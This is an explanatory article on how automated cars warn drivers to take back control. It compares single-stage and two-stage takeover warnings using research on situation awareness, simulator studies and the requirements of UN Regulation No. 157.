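# Two-stage takeover warnings in automated vehicles: how the early alert and the action alert are designed, timed and tested

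## How an automated car hands control back to its driver

A two-stage takeover warning is a pair of alerts that prompts a driver to take back control of a car that has been driving itself. The first alert comes early and signals the driver only to get ready. The second signals the driver to take control now. These warnings are used in cars that can drive themselves only on some roads and in some conditions, so a driver who has been allowed to stop watching the road must at some point start driving again. The usual alternative is a single-stage warning, which is one takeover request with no earlier alert.

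### Who watches the road

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineers' association SAE International. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent text under the same title and has marked it for revision.

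The distinction that matters for takeover warnings is between Level 2 and Level 3 automation. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and immediately corrects the car's mistakes. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car does all of the driving while the feature is on, including watching for hazards and responding to them, even urgent ones. The person in the driver's seat becomes what SAE International calls a "fallback-ready user", who must be able to drive and receptive to a takeover request (in SAE's terms, a "request to intervene").

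A driver at Level 3 has to be receptive, which SAE International compares to noticing a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without having monitored it beforehand. The driver should likewise notice the takeover request, or a burst tyre that drags the car to one side, but has no duty to notice that the glass has dropped out of a door mirror, since that does not affect how the car drives.

A person who plays a game in a Level 3 car is using the car as intended. The first part of ISO's two-part technical report *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020) says the game may even count as the primary task, because driving no longer does. A Level 3 driver still may not sleep or leave the driver's seat. At Level 2, a driver who played the same game would be neglecting the driver's job.

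### Where the car's ability ends

Every Level 3 feature has an operational design domain, the set of conditions its makers designed it for. These may include road type, speed, weather, time of day and the state of the road surface. One of SAE International's examples is a feature that works only on controlled-access motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks.

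A handover becomes necessary when the car leaves that domain, when something in the car fails, or when it meets an event it cannot handle. In a planned takeover, the handover is certain and known minutes ahead, as with a motorway exit that the car's map shows on its route. In an unplanned takeover, the need arises unexpectedly, as with a crash scene round the next bend.

Some cases fall between these, and SAE gives the example of faded lane lines. A car that needs visible lines can get through a short gap by other means, such as its digital map or the vehicle in front. If the lines stay faint for longer, it has to issue a takeover request. The two situations look alike at the start of a faint stretch, so a first warning given there would come before anyone could tell whether a handover would follow. Planned takeovers and uncertain ones like this require different things of a warning, so evidence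 about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

If the driver does not respond, the car may perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, typically a controlled stop. A Level 4 car must always be able to bring itself to a safe stop. SAE's definition of Level 3 does not require this, so a Level 3 car might pull over where there is a clear hard shoulder but have no equivalent option elsewhere. It must still keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the takeover request.

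### From the request to steady driving

The second part of ISO's *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020) sets out a process model for handovers that the car initiates. The car keeps driving itself until it issues the takeover request. A Level 2 system may then switch off immediately, while a Level 3 system enters a "takeover mode", in which it continues driving while it waits for the driver. It then either yields to the driver's intervention or may begin a minimum risk manoeuvre. The driver goes through two phases. In the first, the driver's state changes from passenger-like to ready, and the phase ends with the first significant intervention. In the second, the driver controls the car, well or badly, until it is stable.

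A driver on a motorway may be playing a phone game with both hands when the takeover request sounds. The driver must first notice the request, which a drowsy or deeply absorbed person may do late or not at all. The driver must then look up at the road, but ISO notes that people may want to finish the sentence or the move they are on first. They also have to put the phone somewhere before they can hold the wheel, and move their feet to the pedals. A reclined seat adds to the delay.

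Meanwhile the driver has to understand the situation. Suppose a stationary vehicle blocks the lane and another car is coming up alongside. The driver has to choose whether to brake or change lanes, and whether to go ahead of the other car or behind it. The choice depends on the gap and the difference in speed, and a driver who has just looked up knows neither. Once the driver roughly understands the scene, they decide what to do, make a first real input to the wheel or pedals, and then correct it until the car runs steadily.

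These steps overlap. *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, 2019) describes physical, visual and mental processes that start together at the alert, any of which can finish last. A driver who is eating may decide what to do before finding somewhere to put the food. More often, drivers seem to be physically ready before they are mentally ready. In a 2016 experiment by Zeeb and colleagues that ISO summarises, reading news or watching a video did not delay drivers in putting their hands back on the wheel, which they did almost by reflex, but they then steered noticeably worse.

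The kind of distraction also affects how drivers steer. ISO cites work by Kitazaki and colleagues in which a task that occupied drivers' eyes and hands led them to steer abruptly around a stationary object, while a memory task led them to steer slowly, which left less room.

*Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) describes what the driver and car are actually doing at a given moment, whereas SAE's levels set out what they are supposed to do. It covers three tasks: steering, controlling speed, and monitoring the road. It rates the driver's monitoring from 0 (none) to 1 (full awareness of the situation). While the car steers and controls speed, the driver may watch constantly, now and then, or never, and these count as three separate driving states even in the same car on the same road.

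In a monitoring transition, the driver starts or stops watching the road while the car goes on driving. A control transition changes who steers or who controls speed. If a driver looking at a phone gets a single takeover request, they have to start watching the road and take over the steering and pedals at almost the same time. A first warning can get the driver to start watching earlier, which leaves only the control transition for the second warning.

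Lu and colleagues also class this kind of handover, which the automation starts and the driver must finish, among the riskier ones, because the party receiving control did not choose the moment. They think the party giving up control should prepare the other and make sure they are able to drive, which is close to what the first warning is meant to do. But their review also includes a finding from the 1990s, when researchers were studying separate motorway lanes for automated cars. De Vos, Hoekstra and Hogema found that people preferred to go from not monitoring at all to full manual driving in one step rather than gradually. The finding concerns preference rather than performance, and those lanes never came into general use, but it is a reason not to assume that drivers will welcome an extra stage.

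### What researchers measure, and what they miss

*Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 71 papers and found that they used different names for the same quantity and also applied the same name to different quantities. The definitions below are the most common.

Eyes-on-road time is the time from the takeover request to the driver's first fixation on the road ahead. Some researchers end the measurement earlier, when the eyes first leave the non-driving task. The first fixation shows when the driver could begin to take in the scene, but not whether the driver understood any of it.

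Hands-on-wheel time is the time from the takeover request until the driver's hands are back on the wheel. Because the movement is almost a reflex, this time varies little between easy and hard situations, so it is a poor measure of whether the driver is ready for a hard one. It also doesn't apply to drivers whose hands were already on the wheel.

Takeover time, the most commonly quoted measure, runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input. Researchers usually count an input as deliberate once the wheel has turned 2 degrees or the brake has been pressed to 10% of its travel. But Cao and colleagues list steering thresholds from 0.25 to 10 degrees and braking thresholds from 0.036% to 10%, so two laboratories could report quite different takeover times for the same manoeuvre. A further 30 of the papers they reviewed recorded when the driver switched the automation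 off, which may happen before the driver deliberately steers or brakes.

Measured takeover times therefore vary widely. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite an analysis of 520 takeover cases by Zhang and colleagues in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds and the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The distributions are also skewed, because a minority of drivers take far longer than the mean. A warning designed around the average would give those drivers too little time.

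A shorter takeover time is not always better. Drivers given more notice take longer to act, and McDonald and colleagues estimate that each extra second of notice adds about 0.27 seconds to takeover time. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues at 120 km/h, drivers with five seconds' notice acted after 2.10 seconds on average, and drivers with seven seconds' notice after 2.89. The second group was slower but had about 4.1 seconds left when they acted, compared with 2.9 for the first group.

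For this reason most studies also measure how well the manoeuvre went. One such measure is minimum time to collision. Time to collision is the time left before impact if the car and the obstacle both kept their current speeds, and the minimum is its smallest value during the manoeuvre. A larger minimum is usually safer, but a driver can achieve one by braking violently, which is unpleasant and may endanger the car behind. The measure also requires an obstacle, and a planned handover at a motorway exit may not involve one.

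Maximum acceleration, whether forwards, backwards or sideways, captures the violent braking. It shows how much force the tyres had to transmit and how close the car came to losing grip. On its own it can mislead in the opposite direction, because the value stays very low until the crash if the driver does nothing, so the two measures are best read together.

Situation awareness scores are meant to measure the driver's understanding directly. In the best-known method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, the experimenter stops the simulation and questions the driver about the scene, for instance about where the other vehicles were. This measures awareness at a single moment, and ISO considers the technique hard to use for tracking changes in awareness, which are the main interest in a handover. Researchers can track gaze continuously instead, but that has the same problem as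 eyes-on-road time.

All of these numbers depend on both the scene and the driver. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator experiment in which each participant encountered both a pedestrian and a static crash scene with no other task, during a conversation and during a memory task. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres than crash scenes did, and the type of hazard affected vehicle control more than the secondary task did. The participants were supervising the automation, so the setting was closer to Level 2 than to Level 3. Even so, it would be unwise to compare a single-stage warning from one laboratory with a two-stage warning from another unless the hazards match.

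### One warning and two on the same timeline

A single-stage warning has one lead time: the time from the request to the point where the car would hit the hazard or leave the conditions it can handle. A two-stage warning has two lead times, and the gap between them is the interval:

lead time of the first warning = interval + lead time of the second warning

The table compares both designs against the same limit, for a car travelling at 120 km/h, or about 33 metres per second. The seven-second request and the moment of first input are based on the experiment by Gold and colleagues. The ten-second interval is only an illustration.

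| Time to the limit | Distance to the limit | Single-stage warning | Two-stage warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 s | 567 m | The car drives; the driver plays a game | First warning: the driver starts to prepare |
| 17 to 7 s | 567 to 233 m | No change | Interval: the driver watches the road; the car still steers and brakes |
| 7 s | 233 m | Takeover request: the driver looks up, frees the hands and tries to understand the scene | Second warning, the takeover request proper: the driver, already watching, takes control |
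| about 4 s | about 137 m | First steering or braking input, on average | First input, at this point or earlier |
| 0 s | 0 m | The limit | The limit |

The right-hand column shows what the designer hopes the driver will do, but a driver may ignore the first warning, or look up and then go back to the game. In an uncertain takeover, the steps in the last three rows may never happen, because the lane markings may reappear and let the car drive on.

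Takeover time is measured from the takeover request, which in a two-stage design is the second warning, so it excludes anything the driver did between the two warnings. A two-stage design can therefore produce a shorter takeover time even if the driver needed just as long in total to get ready. This may be a real gain, since the driver prepared while the car was still driving safely, but it comes from starting earlier, and a single request given 17 seconds ahead would have allowed the same early start. A fair comparison has to state whether the two designs have the same lead time from the first alert or from the final request.

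## Why warn a driver twice

A single takeover request could come as early as the first of two warnings, so the benefit of extra time does not by itself justify using two. For planned takeovers, the case for two warnings depends on how drivers regain awareness, leave a task and respond to urgency. For uncertain takeovers, the main reason is that a digital map can mark a risky place well before the car's sensors can confirm a hazard.

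### Hands return before understanding

Drivers take over in just under three seconds on average, and their first movements come sooner. In the 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers looked away from their task after about 0.5 seconds, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5, and checked a mirror after about 3.

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, measured how much a person can take in after looking up. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from a car in the middle lane with four or six other cars around it. Each clip lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds before the screen went black. Participants then placed the other cars on a plan of the road and marked each as slower than their own car, faster, or equally fast.

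The participants recovered different parts of the scene at different rates. They placed cars in the correct lane better after 3 seconds than after 1, but longer clips brought no further gain. Their count of the cars stopped improving significantly at about 7 seconds, and their placement of the cars at about 12. Their judgement of relative speed was still improving between 12 and 20 seconds. To rule out differences between scenes, the researchers showed two groups clips with identical endings but different starting points. The longer clip led to better speed judgements in 23 of 24 pairs.

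Speed probably comes last because an observer can see it only as a change in position over time, and so has to find a car before tracking it. This is awkward for a driver who must decide whether to pull out in front of an overtaking car, because the decision depends on that car's speed.

A driver may be fit to drive sooner than the 20-second figure suggests. The other cars in the clips differed in speed from the participant's car by at most 2.5 metres per second, or 9 km/h, and some by only half that. A car closing at 40 km/h would presumably stand out much sooner. Participants also had to remember every car, whereas a real driver can often ignore those behind. They were watching rather than driving, which could bias the result either way. The paper cites one experiment in which people who were driving remembered hazardous cars better than passive viewers did, and another in which drivers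 were slower to detect hazards.

*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues, 2016) used a task closer to driving. Drivers in a simulator resumed control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard (one that had not yet appeared, such as a pedestrian who might step out). They needed at least 8 seconds to detect the hazard as accurately as drivers who had been in control throughout.

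Tan and Zhang's *The relationship between takeover request lead time and drivers' situation awareness* provides the most direct evidence for planned takeovers. In a supervised online experiment, 31 people each experienced twelve lead times, from 6 to 60 seconds, before a motorway exit. Lead times of 16 seconds or more produced better awareness than those of 6 to 14 seconds, and the benefit levelled off somewhere between 16 and 30 seconds.

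Drivers may take even longer to steady the car. Lu, Coster and de Winter cite simulator studies by Merat and colleagues and by Desmond and colleagues, which suggest that drivers can need 20 to 40 seconds after resuming control to stabilise it fully.

| What the driver regains | Time needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes off the other task | 0.5 s after the request | Gold and colleagues |
| Hands on the wheel | 1.5 s after the request | Gold and colleagues |
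| Which lane each car is in | about 3 s of viewing | Lu, Coster and de Winter |
| How many cars there are | about 7 s of viewing | Lu, Coster and de Winter |
| Detection of a latent hazard, as in manual driving | at least 8 s | Samuel and colleagues |
| Where the cars are | about 12 s of viewing | Lu, Coster and de Winter |
| Awareness for a motorway exit | levels off at 16–30 s | Tan and Zhang |
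| Relative speeds | still improving at 20 s | Lu, Coster and de Winter |

An experiment at the University of Leeds complicates this account. In *Coming Back into the Loop*, Louw, Markkula and colleagues (2017) divided 75 drivers into five groups and varied how much each group could see while the car drove itself. Some had a clear view. For others, a grey filter partly or wholly hid the road for 100 seconds, and one of those groups also answered quiz questions. The view then cleared, and an "uncertainty alert" prompted the driver to watch the road and intervene if necessary. In two of the six events, the vehicle ahead braked hard three seconds later.

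Drivers who had seen less were slower to take over, but they began to avoid the vehicle ahead no later than the others. Late avoidance predicted a crash, but a long takeover time did not. The drivers who crashed began to brake or steer only once the time to collision had dropped below about 3.3 seconds. Louw and colleagues conclude that designers should aim for early avoidance rather than quick takeovers.

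The result also suggests that a few seconds of looking at the road may be enough when the only hazard is a braking vehicle straight ahead. The longer recovery times matter more when a driver has to check traffic in several lanes, such as when moving across to an exit.

Drivers may not be able to judge how long they need before taking over. In a study by Lu, Coster and de Winter, participants who found the task hard or felt short of time placed the cars no less accurately than the rest, so a driver's sense of readiness may be a poor measure of what the driver has understood.

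Together, these results give a driver good reason to start looking at the road between 8 and 20 seconds before taking over. In a planned takeover, the car can easily allow that much time. But the results do not show that looking and taking over need separate signals.

### People leave a task in steps

Janssen, Iqbal and colleagues (2019), in *Interrupted by my car?*, treat a handover as an interruption of the kind psychologists have long studied in office work and elsewhere. They divide it into ten stages, from the original task through the alert and the period of driving to the resumption of the task. Between the alert and the takeover they expect "interleaving", in which the driver alternates between looking at the road and doing the task before putting the task aside.

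Nagaraju, Ansah and colleagues (2021), in *How Will Drivers Take Back Control in Automated Vehicles?*, tested this at the University of New Hampshire with 19 students and a computer driving game. While the simulated car drove itself, each student played a guessing game by typing messages on a laptop. After 100 seconds, the student heard a beep and a spoken notice of a narrow road and merging traffic ahead, and could take over at any time from then on. Anyone who had not done so heard an emergency alert 8 seconds before the critical point. The two alerts were 7 seconds apart in one condition and 22 in the other, so the first came 15 or 30 seconds before the critical point.

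In 71 of 110 handovers (64.5%), students went back to the guessing game at least once after looking at the road. In the other 39, they dropped the game and went straight to driving. They went back to the game in 49% of handovers when they had 15 seconds and in 80% when they had 30 seconds.

The extra time also changed what students did with the game:

| After the first alert, the student | 15 s available | 30 s available |
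|---|---|---|
| stopped playing at once | 19 | 12 |
| played on but did not finish the round | 29 | 19 |
| finished the round, then stopped | 7 | 13 |
| finished the round and began another | 0 | 11 |

A first warning can therefore let people reach a natural stopping point, and more of them did so with the longer interval. But in a fifth of the longer handovers, the student reached that point and then started a new round. Nagaraju and colleagues take this as a sign that some drivers will treat the game as the main activity and driving as the interruption.

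In the short condition, students took control an average of 9.8 seconds after the first alert, almost 3 seconds after the emergency alert. In the long condition, they took control an average of 19.2 seconds after the first alert, almost 3 seconds before the emergency alert. Given enough time, many students did not need the emergency alert, but it was there for those whose attention had returned to the game.

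The experiment was limited because the road was empty, a crash had no real consequences, and six of the students had no driving licence. Every handover also had two alerts, so the results show how people behave between warnings but not whether two warnings work better than one.

Wintersberger, Green and Riener (2017), in *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, reach a similar sequence by analysing the handover itself. Their taxonomy adds a preparation phase before the takeover request for "scheduled" (planned) handovers. The driver then perceives the request, suspends the other task and takes over. They also distinguish a "sufficient" handover, when the driver is physically able to steer and control speed, from a "full" one, when the driver is fully aware of the situation. Suspending a task may take longer as cars become more automated, because people may turn their seats or eat a meal.

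The preparation phase has to be long enough for the driver to regain awareness without stress, but short enough to be taken seriously. Wintersberger and colleagues warn that a driver who gets notice too early may ignore it and pick a moment of their own.

Takeover times vary widely when drivers are in no hurry. Eriksson and Stanton measured a range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in non-critical situations, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017). Their paper, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), notes that most research had studied urgent handovers and neglected more frequent ones, such as planned motorway exits. The case for stepwise disengagement applies mainly to planned takeovers, because drivers in an emergency have no time to finish a sentence or a round of a game.

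### Urgency should match the time left

A takeover request with five seconds left has to make the driver act at once. The same alarm half a minute before a motorway exit would make the situation seem more urgent than it is. *Usefulness and satisfaction of take-over requests for highly automated driving* (Bazilinskyy, Eriksson and colleagues, 2017) recommends highly urgent signals when time is short, and suggests that a request given long in advance can leave the driver more discretion.

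Designers can make one signal sound more urgent than another. In an online survey of 1,692 people that the paper summarises, respondents rated beeps as more urgent when they came faster. In another, 2,669 people from 95 countries each rated ten spoken requests, and faster speech sounded more urgent. The wording, such as "Take over now" or "Note, take over", also affected how urgent the requests sounded.

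These ratings do not measure what drivers will do. The evidence that people miss a mild signal at the last moment is indirect. In one simulator experiment, drivers took about 0.6 seconds longer to start steering when the request came through lights alone than when it came through sound or seat vibration. The researchers concluded that lights convey little urgency or go unnoticed. But the experiment compared signals to different senses, and a quiet tone might work better than a light.

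A forceful signal that comes too early also has drawbacks. Huang and Pitts, cited by Liang and colleagues, warn that drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they then decide not to respond. Participants in the experiments that Bazilinskyy and colleagues summarise found loud beeps useful but unpleasant, and people who dislike a warning may switch it off.

A single fixed signal has to work for every driver, including one who would respond to a gentle reminder and one who is still playing a game when time runs out. With two signals, the first can be a reminder and the second an alarm. A single request that grows louder and faster as the exit approaches also has two stages, because it begins as a reminder and ends as an alarm.

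Matching a warning's strength to the urgency of the situation justifies two warnings only when there is an early, calm period in which a gentle signal makes sense. A planned takeover always has such a period. When an obstacle appears five seconds ahead, there is no such period, and the same reasoning supports one strong alarm.

### A map can flag a place before sensors find a hazard

Cameras and radar have limited range, and even a perfect sensor cannot detect a pedestrian who has not yet stepped onto the road. A takeover request that depends on detecting the hazard will often come late. A map can show that the car is approaching a pedestrian crossing or junction that is still beyond sensor range, though it cannot show whether anyone will be there.

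Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond mere take-over requests*, based a two-stage warning on this difference. Twelve seconds before a pedestrian crossing, the simulated car gave a monitoring request, a gong followed by the words "Please monitor". The car kept driving, but in SAE's terms it dropped from Level 3 to Level 2 for a few seconds. If it detected pedestrians crossing, it gave a takeover request 7 seconds later, with 5 seconds left. If nobody crossed, it cancelled the monitoring request after the crossing and the driver could return to the other task.

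In the design by Lu, Zhang and colleagues, the second warning gives the driver information that nobody could have had at the time of the first. For this reason, they distinguish it from what other researchers call a two-step takeover request, which always requires the driver to take over.

A simple comparison shows why the certainty of the handover matters. Let *p* be the share of flagged places where a takeover turns out to be necessary. Let *H* be the burden of a handover on the driver, and *M* the burden of a short spell of watching. An early takeover request at every flagged place costs *H* each time. A monitoring request costs *M* each time, plus *H* in the cases where a takeover follows. The monitoring request is the lighter burden when:

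M + pH < H, or M < (1 − p)H

If pedestrians are crossing at one flagged place in ten, the monitoring request is better as long as watching is less than 90% as burdensome as taking over. In a planned takeover *p* is 1, so this threshold falls to zero and the monitoring request loses its advantage. The calculation omits two disadvantages of the monitoring request. A handover with 5 seconds left is more hurried than one with 12, and drivers may lose trust in first warnings that are usually not followed by a takeover request.

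The first warning can come from a drop in the car's confidence as well as from a map, as with the faded lane lines described earlier. Tijerina and colleagues studied a notification based on the car's confidence in its lane tracking. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath displayed a symbol when the vehicle ahead was driving between two lanes and it was unclear what it would do next. When the automation then failed, drivers who had seen the symbol intervened with more time to spare than those who had not.

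Other researchers have tried continuous displays, such as a light bar showing how well the automation is performing. Lu, Zhang and colleagues point out that such a display either distracts drivers from their other task or goes unnoticed when they are absorbed in it. A monitoring request interrupts drivers only when there is a reason to look up.

Some failures give no early sign. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite records of 2,616 times that automated test cars on public roads returned to manual control between 2014 and 2016. System failures such as software discrepancies accounted for 52% of them, and external conditions such as poorly marked lanes for 11%. The figures are old and come from test vehicles, so the shares may be quite different in cars on sale today. Still, a map could give early warning of some poorly marked lanes but very few software faults.

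### Older alarms with two levels

Before automated cars existed, designers of crash warnings for manually driven cars already distinguished a cautionary warning, which draws attention to a developing hazard, from an imminent one, which means the driver must brake or steer at once. The Leeds simulator had such a graded system, in which a symbol showed the driver the gap to the vehicle ahead and an alarm sounded when the time to collision fell to 2 seconds.

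The collision avoidance system on airliners is a closer parallel. It first gives a traffic advisory, which alerts the crew to a nearby aircraft so that they can look for it and prepare. If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend. A traffic advisory resembles a monitoring request in that pilots are not supposed to manoeuvre on it alone, and it may well pass without a resolution advisory.

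A third precedent is the likelihood alarm, which Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, among others, have studied outside driving. Unlike an ordinary alarm, which is either on or off, it gives different notifications depending on how likely the critical event is, so the operator can tell a possible problem from a near-certain one.

The time left before a handover is easy to confuse with the probability of one. Before a planned motorway exit, the handover is equally certain at both warnings, and only the time left has changed. Before a pedestrian crossing, the probability has changed too, so the likelihood alarm is the better model. These precedents don't settle how early the first warning should come in an automated car, because pilots and manual drivers are already flying or driving when an alert reaches them, while a Level 3 driver may be watching a film.

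### Would one earlier request do as well?

A sceptic can accept nearly all of this evidence and still want only one warning. If drivers need 16 to 30 seconds to prepare for a motorway exit, the car can request a takeover 30 seconds before it. That would have been enough for even the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment. A single warning is also simpler, since the driver has one signal to learn and cannot confuse it with another.

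The lead time of a single request can also vary with the situation. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long a driver will need and add a buffer. Gomaa, Engel and colleagues ran two user studies of rural and urban driving (*Your Interface, Your Control*, 2025). They suggest longer lead times for non-hazardous takeovers in complex surroundings and shorter ones for hazardous takeovers in simple surroundings.

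The objection fails when it is uncertain whether the driver will need to take over. An early request would make the driver take over at every crossing, usually unnecessarily, and a request that waited for the sensors to confirm the need would come too late to be early. Predicting the driver's needs more accurately would not help, because the car lacks information about the road.

The case for warning twice is weaker when the takeover is planned. A driver who promptly obeys a 30-second request gives up most of those 30 seconds of automated driving. In the New Hampshire experiment, students went straight from the game to driving in more than a third of handovers. Taking over early reduces comfort more than safety. Liang and colleagues expect outcomes to decline moderately when the lead time is unnecessarily long, with safety and the quality of the manoeuvre staying high. Some people may even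 prefer the long notice, since they cite a study by Yin and Pan in which older participants preferred 45 seconds to 15.

A single early request works less well when drivers put off taking over. In 19 of the 110 New Hampshire handovers, the student had not taken over when the time ran out, even after two alerts. A designer could state a deadline in the request, such as "take over within 30 seconds", and let the driver choose when to take over. But a driver who had gone back to a game would then need a reminder shortly before the deadline, which would be a second warning.

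## What vehicle rules require and what cars on the road do

A car that drives itself on motorways must meet *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) in the European Union and other places that apply it. *UN Regulation No. 157* prescribes when a takeover request starts, which signals it uses and what the car does if the driver does not respond. The manufacturer must demonstrate all of this to inspectors before the car can get approval.

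*UN Regulation No 157* applies to automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods once the driver switches them on. They may work only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original 2021 version capped their speed at 60 km/h. The 2023 text allows up to 130 km/h and includes rules for automatic lane changes. The Council of the EU listed No. 157 among the regulations up for amendment in June 2026, so a designer should check for later changes.

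### From the first signal to a standstill

No. 157 calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and the time it lasts the "transition phase". Before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must give the request early enough to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load that has fallen off a lorry, it must give the request as soon as it detects the event. It must also give the request immediately after a system failure, or when the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

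The takeover request must combine a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both. A status light near the driver's line of sight must change, for instance by switching colour or flashing slowly, and the instruction to take over must include a picture of hands and a steering wheel. At the same moment, the car suspends any non-driving content on its own screens. This would stop a film on the dashboard but not the guessing game that the New Hampshire students played on a laptop.

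Within four seconds, the car must escalate the warning and include a signal the driver can feel, such as a brief jolt of the brakes. The warning must stay at the higher level until the request ends. If the driver still has not responded, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre. It may begin the manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the request started, or immediately if there is a severe failure.

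| Time since the request began | What the car does if the driver does not respond |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration, suspends its own screens and keeps driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include a signal the driver can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begins the minimum risk manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights |
| About 19 s, with the manoeuvre starting at 10 s from 130 km/h | Comes to a standstill |

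The last row assumes that the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most it should normally aim for. It may slow down sooner. It should stop where the risk is lowest. This may be the hard shoulder if the car can change lanes by itself; otherwise it is usually the lane the car is already in. The driver must then restart the engine before using the system again.

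The ten-second minimum is shorter than the 16 to 30 seconds at which awareness levelled off in Tan and Zhang's experiment, but manufacturers may give drivers longer.

A driver can also take over too soon. The driver can end a takeover request by using the off switch, by steering, braking or accelerating with their hands on the wheel, or just by taking hold of the wheel if the car confirms that they are attentive. One sign of attention is enough, such as looking mainly at the road ahead or looking at the mirrors. But drivers look up and take the wheel well before they understand the traffic situation, so the car may hand control to someone who has only just looked up. The regulation's checks cannot distinguish that person from one who has been watching the traffic for 20 seconds, which a first warning is supposed to give drivers time to do.

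### An early warning about the driver

No. 157 requires one kind of alert before a takeover request, triggered by the driver's condition rather than the road ahead. The car must keep checking that the driver can respond. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have each shown in the past 30 seconds that the driver is available. When it finds the driver unavailable, it must immediately give a distinctive warning. If that warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request.

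A driver who has dozed off could therefore get this warning for up to 15 seconds, then the takeover request for at least another 10, before the car begins to stop. Like a monitoring request, the warning may not lead to a takeover request, because the driver can end it by showing signs of being awake. But it gives no information about an approaching exit or hazard, and an alert driver may never receive it.

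### Why an escalating request is still one warning

Under the regulation, the driver is supposed to take control from the first signal onwards, and the stronger signal at four seconds only repeats that instruction. The ten-second count towards a minimum risk manoeuvre also starts with the first signal. The regulation's two levels of urgency therefore differ from a true two-stage design, in which the first warning comes before the takeover request and does not start the count.

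Regulation No. 157 leaves almost no room for a designer to blur this distinction with a single long request that starts as a reminder and slowly becomes an alarm. If a car issued its takeover request 30 seconds before an exit, it would have to escalate within four seconds and then keep up the stronger warning, including vibration, for the remaining 26 seconds or until the driver took over. Its screens would also switch off when the request began, so a driver watching a film on them would lose 30 seconds of viewing.

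Under the regulation, the car also cannot withdraw a takeover request, which ends only when the driver switches the system off or the minimum risk manoeuvre begins. If a car requested a takeover because the lane markings were fading, the request would have to continue even if the markings reappeared.

A single early takeover request that stays gentle for 30 seconds would not comply with UN Regulation No. 157, even if it worked well in a simulator. A manufacturer that wants to give drivers long, calm notice, or notice that the system can cancel, has to use a separate signal before the request.

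### How much room there is for a first warning

The regulation neither requires such a signal before an approaching handover nor forbids one. The room for it depends on what the car knows.

A planned exit leaves plenty of time for an early alert. The car may have data on the exit from the moment the driver switches the system on, and it can announce the handover at any point before the request is due. The driver's film can keep playing until the request, when the duty to suspend the screens begins, though a manufacturer could choose to stop it earlier.

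Unplanned events leave less time for an early alert. Once the car detects roadworks it cannot handle, it must issue the takeover request at once and cannot begin with ten seconds of gentle notice. An early alert would have to rely on earlier, less certain information, such as a map entry or a traffic report.

Faded lane lines are harder to classify. No. 157 gives missing lane markings as an example of an unplanned event, but some cars can drive through a short gap in the markings. The most natural reading is that the car must issue a request only once the gap is more than it can handle, which would allow a warning before then. An approval authority might read the rule more strictly.

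A monitoring request raises a further problem because the system, while on, must do all of the driving and handle every situation, including failures. A manufacturer could suggest that the driver look up, but the car would have to remain safe if the driver ignored the suggestion. In the design by Lu, Zhang and colleagues, the car dropped to Level 2 and relied on the driver. No. 157 appears to rule that out, because when the system switches off, the car may not pass automatically to another function that continuously steers or controls its speed. The pedestrian crossing in their experiment could not arise on these roads, though a stretch of unclear lane markings could.

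Designers also have to consider which controls drivers might use after the first warning. The car must start a takeover request if the driver presses the brake or accelerator beyond a set threshold or switches on the indicator. A driver who responds to the first warning by signalling for the exit could therefore trigger the second well before its planned time.

### What approved cars have in common

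Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot gained German approval under No. 157 in 2021, and BMW brought its Personal Pilot L3 to the 7 Series in 2024. Both are Level 3 systems that must stay within the regulation's limits, but those limits allow differences. One manufacturer can escalate after two seconds and another after four, and one can begin the minimum risk manoeuvre at ten seconds while another waits longer. Approval under No. 157 therefore does not show whether a car gives a first warning.

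Approved cars must also record why each takeover request occurred. The categories in the 2021 text include planned events, unplanned events, an unavailable driver, a driver who is absent or unbuckled, and system failures. If manufacturers or regulators published these records, researchers could work out what share of real handovers leaves time for an early notice. The test-car records from 2014 to 2016 are poorly suited to estimating this share.

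### The new United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved rules for automated driving in general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous systems. The rules come in two parallel texts because countries belong to two different treaties. Under UN Regulation No. 185, member countries recognise each other's official approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a model that countries write into their own law, and it also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own cars.

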